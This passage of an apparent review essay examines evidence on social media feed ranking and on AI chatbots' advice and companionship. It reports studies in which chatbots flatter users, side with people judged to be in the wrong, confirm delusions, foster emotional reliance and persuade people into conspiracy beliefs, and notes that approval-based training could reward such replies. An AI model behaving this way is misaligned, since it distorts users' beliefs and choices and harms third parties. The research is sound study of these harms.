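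Accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence seem to make all ranking manipulative, including the benign kind. That seems too broad, because a newspaper's readers don't know which stories the editor left out either. The two-system model supports a narrower complaint. The last *p*/(1 − *p*) items in a session are those the user watches after she has had enough, and they keep her there by bypassing her judgment. Those items made up half the session in the example where moreishness reached 10/11, but none of the equally long session in the example where the company found better videos. Autonomy gives us a reason to object to the first feed and not the second, even before we know how either affects anyone's health.

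It is unclear how much real scrolling is like this, and some of it is plainly deliberate. Milli and colleagues cite studies of YouTube that found people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, rather than by following recommendations down a "rabbit hole." Someone who subscribes to a channel and watches it every week has made a choice, whatever we think of the channel.

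### Six weeks without the platform

The most direct evidence on welfare comes from people who agree to leave a platform. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report two experiments conducted before the 2020 US election. The experiments had 35,000 participants, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025). Some participants deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while the comparison groups did so for only the first week.

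Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Some people may have been affected more than the average. In exploratory analysis, the Facebook gain came from people over 35 and the Instagram gain from women under 25.

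These results concern the whole platform. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranking, but also her cousins' photos, her running club's page and the invitations sent there. Trials that changed only the ranking have found no effect on well-being over seven weeks on X or six months in the experiment by Stray and colleagues. So there is decent evidence that a break from a platform makes people feel slightly better, but much less that ranking is the reason.

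The effect of a break may also differ from the effect of the feed. Suppose ten years of short videos have worn down a man's patience for books. Six weeks away might not bring it back, in which case a trial would miss this large harm. Measuring it would require comparing his life with one in which he never started watching, and nobody can assign him to that. The comparison groups also took a week's break, so the estimates leave out any lasting benefit of that week. On the other hand, the last weeks before an election may be an unusually good time to stay off Facebook, which would make the benefit look larger than usual.

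The length of an experiment also matters for attitudes. Joshua Tucker, who worked on the study by Guess and colleagues, told Marketplace that two years on a chronological feed might have given a different answer from three months (*Virality, algorithms and echo chambers*). He added that people get political information from many other places during an election.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

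When one person leaves a platform, her friends still make plans there, so she misses out on their jokes and sometimes their parties. A trial that removes scattered individuals therefore measures the effect of being absent from a platform that everyone else uses. That may be worse for a person than using the platform, and also worse than if the platform didn't exist.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students who used TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts while other students stayed. They also asked what the students would pay, or need to be paid, if the others left too. Both questions had real money at stake. On average, students wanted money to leave on their own but would have paid for everyone to leave, themselves included.

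An invented example shows how both can be true. Compared with a world without the platform, Maya is $20 worse off if she and all her friends use it, and $70 worse off if they use it and she doesn't. She would want $50 to leave by herself, but she would pay $20 for everyone to leave. An economist who asked only about leaving alone would conclude that the platform is worth $50 to her, even though she would be better off if it had never existed.

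This makes people's continued return weaker evidence that a feed is good for them. When Maya opens the app each night, she shows that it is better than her other options that night. If her friends used to meet on Thursdays and now send each other videos instead, the app has helped remove an option that might have been better. In the model of two systems, *W* has fallen, so the feed looks like a better use of her time even though it hasn't improved.

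The trap comes from everyone being on the platform, though, so Instagram with a chronological feed could produce it too. People are also guessing when they put a price on a world without the platform, because they haven't lived in one for years. Even if most students would be better off without it, someone who knows nobody nearby with her rare illness might lose the only people who understand it.

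Ranking can also affect a whole society by changing what people post, which trials of individuals can't detect either. Journalists, politicians and entertainers learn what the algorithm promotes and produce more of it. Milli and colleagues point out that this changes the chronological feed too, since that feed consists of whatever people have chosen to post. In every trial described above, both groups were reading posts by people who wrote for the existing algorithms.

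### What a ranked feed does for people

A feed that showed Maya only the accounts she followed could never show her a cook she hadn't heard of. On X, the ranked feed contained about a fifth more posts from entertainment accounts than the chronological one did. Ranking can also keep out untrustworthy content. People saw more of it when Guess and colleagues removed ranking, and *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the 2020 Election*, published by Tech Policy Press, notes that they were also less satisfied with what they saw. Critics who want to restore chronological feeds by law should take these results seriously. Chronological feeds also favor the people who post most often, who rarely have the most worthwhile things to say.

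The small effects on attitudes are also evidence. If ranking were as powerful as some critics claim, three months without it should probably have changed users' political views at least slightly, even allowing for the accounts they already followed. As Kallus's bounds show, an average effect can be close to zero even when people moved in opposite directions. That is a reason to look for such people, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

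On present evidence, platforms seem mildly harmful compared with life without the feed, and the effect of ranking is uncertain. Measures of mood show the same pattern. The objections from endorsement and autonomy are stronger, because people reject much of the political content that ranking selects for them and can't see how it was selected. A company could accept all of this and reply that its users feel fine. That reply is somewhat convincing for a man who scrolls for half an hour on the train when he would otherwise stare out of the window, but less so for someone who keeps scrolling after the time they meant to stop.

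The criteria can also conflict over how to improve a feed. One of the alternatives that Stray and colleagues tested added news from reliable and politically varied sources. It reduced affective polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, among the largest effects in the study, but worsened users' reports of their experience by 0.068. Well-being didn't change detectably. The change was a step backward by users' reports about their feeds but a small step forward in their feelings toward political opponents, which also benefits people who never installed the new feed.

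The alternative ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults reduced polarization by almost as much (0.042), without significantly worsening users' experience. Averaged over all five new rankings, daily use changed little, falling by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit and rising by about 19 on X. A company that offered its users the constructive-post ranking, told them what it did and let them switch it off would risk little on any of the four criteria.

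## Advice and companionship from chatbots

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among posts that other people wrote, a chatbot writes to one person, gives reasons and answers objections. Suppose Maya quarrels with her sister over who should look after their mother, and asks a chatbot what to do. It might give her more to think about by asking how her sister sees the matter and pointing out something Maya has overlooked. Or it might tell her that her sister is toxic and write a message that Maya could send without thinking the matter through.

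### False beliefs, borrowed judgments and scripted actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgments are not true to her own values; or
- her actions are out of line with her values.

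A conversation with a chatbot disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. The researchers give the example of a man deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure him, without his noticing, into putting economic needs above wildlife. Or he might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and have the chatbot write a public comment that doesn't express his view.

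The definition doesn't include how much power or money someone has. A prisoner can still understand his situation and act on his values within it, and being rich doesn't keep someone from being deceived about theirs.

Losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower anyone either. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go. On this account, a lost skill matters only if she needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. If Maya had a chatbot write every difficult message for ten years, she might lose such a skill and find it hard to tell her sister what she really thinks.

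This definition is broader than most definitions of manipulation. A chatbot that gives wrong information about a medicine disempowers the user who believes it, even if it wasn't trying to trick her. The definition also leaves open which values count as a user's own if months of conversation have changed them.

### How often it happens

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to the potential created by a doctor's control over a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about the illness, which exists even if the doctor never misuses that control.

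One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusion. These are the results for one week in December 2025:

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
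| Severe potential to distort value judgments | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user was in severe difficulty, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates also vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

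When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it did so more often by emphatically agreeing with their suspicions than by inventing things, which it seldom did. These suspicions were most commonly about what someone else was thinking or feeling. In some of the worst conversations, users asked whether they were imagining that people were following them, and took each reply that they weren't imagining it as further proof.

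In other conversations, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, and then regretted it. They made remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, presumably because they still held them.

### What the transcripts cannot show

The researchers looked at each conversation on its own. They couldn't see whether a user sent the message, how the other person took it, or whether the user regretted it a week later and told a friend instead of Claude, so they think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low.

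That is likely if we want to know how many users hold distorted beliefs or act against their values. But the figures could also be too high if we want to know how many do so *because of Claude*. A man who tells a chatbot that his neighbors are spying on him may have believed it for years, and might otherwise have found people online who agreed with him. A transcript doesn't show what users would have believed or done without the chatbot, so we can't tell how much it added.

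The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the software could still rate a moderate case as severe or a severe one as moderate. And the results come from one company's users, who may differ from people who use other chatbots.

### Advice that people follow

Experiments can supply the missing baseline. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave advice to the hobby group, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it.

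Participants didn't seem more careful when more was at stake. Over 60% followed advice that software had rated as high-stakes. They were slightly more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that had their personal details than from one that didn't (77.7% vs. 73.6%).

Good advice is worth following, so people who follow a lot of advice haven't necessarily stopped thinking. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports that experts ranked chatbots' advice on well-being above the top-voted replies on Reddit. In an experiment in *Tailored to you* (2026), few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. People seem to notice bad reasoning, so the greater danger is probably bad advice with plausible reasons.

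The advice didn't make people measurably happier. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal question felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The early drop isn't worrying, since talking about a problem can be unpleasant even when it helps. The later result is more disappointing, but a woman who booked a scan on a chatbot's advice may be no happier three weeks later, even if the scan saves her life. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show how the advice compares with a friend's or with no advice.

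Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether some people had been harmed in ways the average didn't show. In every group, about 6–8% got clearly worse on short tests for depression or anxiety. The similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive. If 7% get worse with the advice and 7% without it, by Kallus's bounds the advice could have made anywhere from none to 7% of people worse. The study also replaced potentially harmful replies using a filter that ordinary users may not have.

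### Advice that takes the user's side

People often ask for advice because they are in a dispute, and chatbots tend to side with whoever is asking. In the version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of problematic actions, including lying and forging a signature.

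The researchers then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot affirmed them rated themselves about one point more in the right, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, than people whose chatbot criticized them. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those the chatbot had criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had affirmed. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

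In another of the experiments, which used imagined conflicts, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. Labeling replies as "written by AI" therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

Being less willing to apologize isn't always bad. Someone who stops apologizing to a bullying boss may be better off, and nobody checked who was right in the real conflicts. The experiments with imagined conflicts avoid this problem because they used cases where the Reddit forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. The researchers compared affirming replies with critical ones rather than neutral ones, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement.

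A single conversation is also too short to show whether effects build up over time. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that they can, because users of sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social lives.

### Company

Many people talk to chatbots for company, and this may make them feel better at the time. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was negative. The study didn't test whether the improvement lasted.

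Longer studies are less encouraging. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations.

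The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT by voice or to type. Among people who used it for the same amount of time, those with voice were slightly less lonely. But people with the most expressive voice used ChatGPT for about 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed, and comparing people with equal usage leaves out any effect of that extra time. Because everyone had a chatbot, the study also doesn't show whether having one makes people lonelier.

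In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a chatbot's manner by adjusting a model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. This behaviour included joking, claiming to have feelings and confiding in the user. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of the model every weekday for four weeks, and in another, 1,506 did so only once.

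At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers describe this as *wanting* something more while *liking* it less, a pattern also found in addiction. Four weeks of daily conversation did not detectably improve people's psychological or social health.

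This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that people had become dependent. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are also sad at the end of a good holiday. The lack of any benefit is a stronger reason for concern.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people for longer, surveying 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for the many users who didn't answer the second survey, but people who were already withdrawing from their friends may have been the ones who kept using the companion.

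A chatbot can also help people feel connected. In a randomized trial with university students, an AI well-being program reduced loneliness and increased students' sense of belonging, though both effects were tiny (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026).

The effect of talking to a chatbot probably depends on what the conversations replace. A housebound widow who would otherwise watch television alone loses little by talking to one. A teenager who skips football practice to talk to one may miss out on friends he would have made there.

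### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can change people for the better comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed the theory with a GPT-4 model that argued against it, while others talked to the model about something unrelated. The discussions reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

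The chatbot responded to the evidence each person gave, which a leaflet can't do. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the chatbot's claims and found nearly all of them true. So it seems to have changed people's minds by giving them good reasons, and their beliefs became more accurate. The conversation empowered them, as *Who's in Charge?* defines the term.

The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against theories that participants were unsure about. It was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and participants rated it more highly when it argued for the theory. Instructing it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. If that holds for other topics,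 a rule requiring accuracy protects users better than a rule against persuasion, which would also have prevented the conversations that reduced belief.

### Judging the advice about Maya's sister

Suppose the chatbot tells Maya that she is right and writes an angry message for her, which she sends. Whether this harms her depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have waited overnight and then called her sister, the advice probably made her worse off. If she would have asked a friend who always takes her side, the chatbot may have made no difference to her. Her sister, who did not choose to involve a chatbot, can be harmed too.

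Maya will probably approve of the advice that evening. Her opinion a month later would be better evidence, particularly if she has heard her sister's side by then. But she might still approve only because the chatbot convinced her that her sister is toxic, so we would also want to know whether that is true.

Having a chatbot write the message doesn't by itself threaten Maya's autonomy. If she knows what she wants to say but struggles to put it politely, she is still deciding for herself. The message is a problem if she accepted the chatbot's judgment of her sister without forming her own, when the chatbot would have taken her sister's side just as readily. A companion chatbot might threaten her autonomy in a similar way, by using her loneliness to keep her talking.

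The evidence gives little reason to expect lasting gains in welfare from chatbots' advice or companionship, and some reason to fear that heavy use of chatbots for companionship does harm. But most of these studies followed people for only a few weeks, so they can't rule out that one piece of good advice changed someone's life, or that years with a companion would leave someone unable to make friends.

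### Why approval is a poor training signal

Sharma and colleagues analyzed over 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. Approval was below average only when there were signs that users had acted or made value judgments against their own values, and those signs often included regret.

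Ratings therefore seem to reveal harm mainly when the user has noticed it. Training a chatbot to maximize approval would discourage messages that users immediately regret, but could encourage the chatbot to confirm a delusion, because a deluded user is grateful. Many ratings also come too early to reflect the consequences. Maya might give the angry message a thumbs up before her sister has read it.

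The effect on training may be weaker than these ratings suggest. Developers often train a chatbot with a *preference model*, software that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much.

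Developers could collect better ratings by asking later. Kirk and colleagues point out that people's first ratings of a relationship-seeking chatbot overestimate how engaging they will find it after a month. A developer could wait several weeks, ask consenting users whether they are still glad of a piece of advice, and give those answers more weight than the initial thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

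### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how their models should influence people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Several passages closely resemble the criteria in this debate.

| Subject | Wording | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acceptable reliance is the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection" | Endorsement |
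| Engagement | Claude should be engaging only as "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" is | Endorsement and welfare |
| Well-being | Claude should give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user" | Welfare |
| Manipulation | It means influencing people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency" | Autonomy |

The document also offers a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover, something has probably gone wrong. This test would identify the pension trick as manipulation, which the EU's ban probably doesn't cover. It is less useful against flattery, since many people wouldn't be upset to learn that a chatbot had agreed with them.

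Some of these instructions are hard to follow from inside a conversation. Claude has to guess what a user would endorse on reflection, usually from a few messages. The constitution's example is easy. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, unless she has said she wants to improve. But Maya hasn't said whether she wants to get better at handling quarrels. The constitution also says that people should leave a conversation "feeling better off," but flattered users feel better off too, so the feeling doesn't show whether Claude helped them.

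The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also tells models not to flatter users or steer them toward hidden goals. Its section on respecting users' real-world ties discourages behavior that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and neither users nor companies building on the model can override that section. Anthropic leaves more to judgment. Claude may provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support, and companies may have it play a relationship persona in a companionship app, as long as it stays honest. It is easier to check whether a model follows a firm rule, but such a rule may not suit the housebound widow.

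Neither document shows how the models behave, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to theirs. The conversations in *Who's in Charge?* took place a month before Anthropic published the constitution. Repeating the count with newer models would show whether disempowering conversations have become rarer, though changes in who uses Claude could also affect the result. A better test would give the same difficult requests to models trained with and without these instructions, then ask people some weeks later what they did with the advice.
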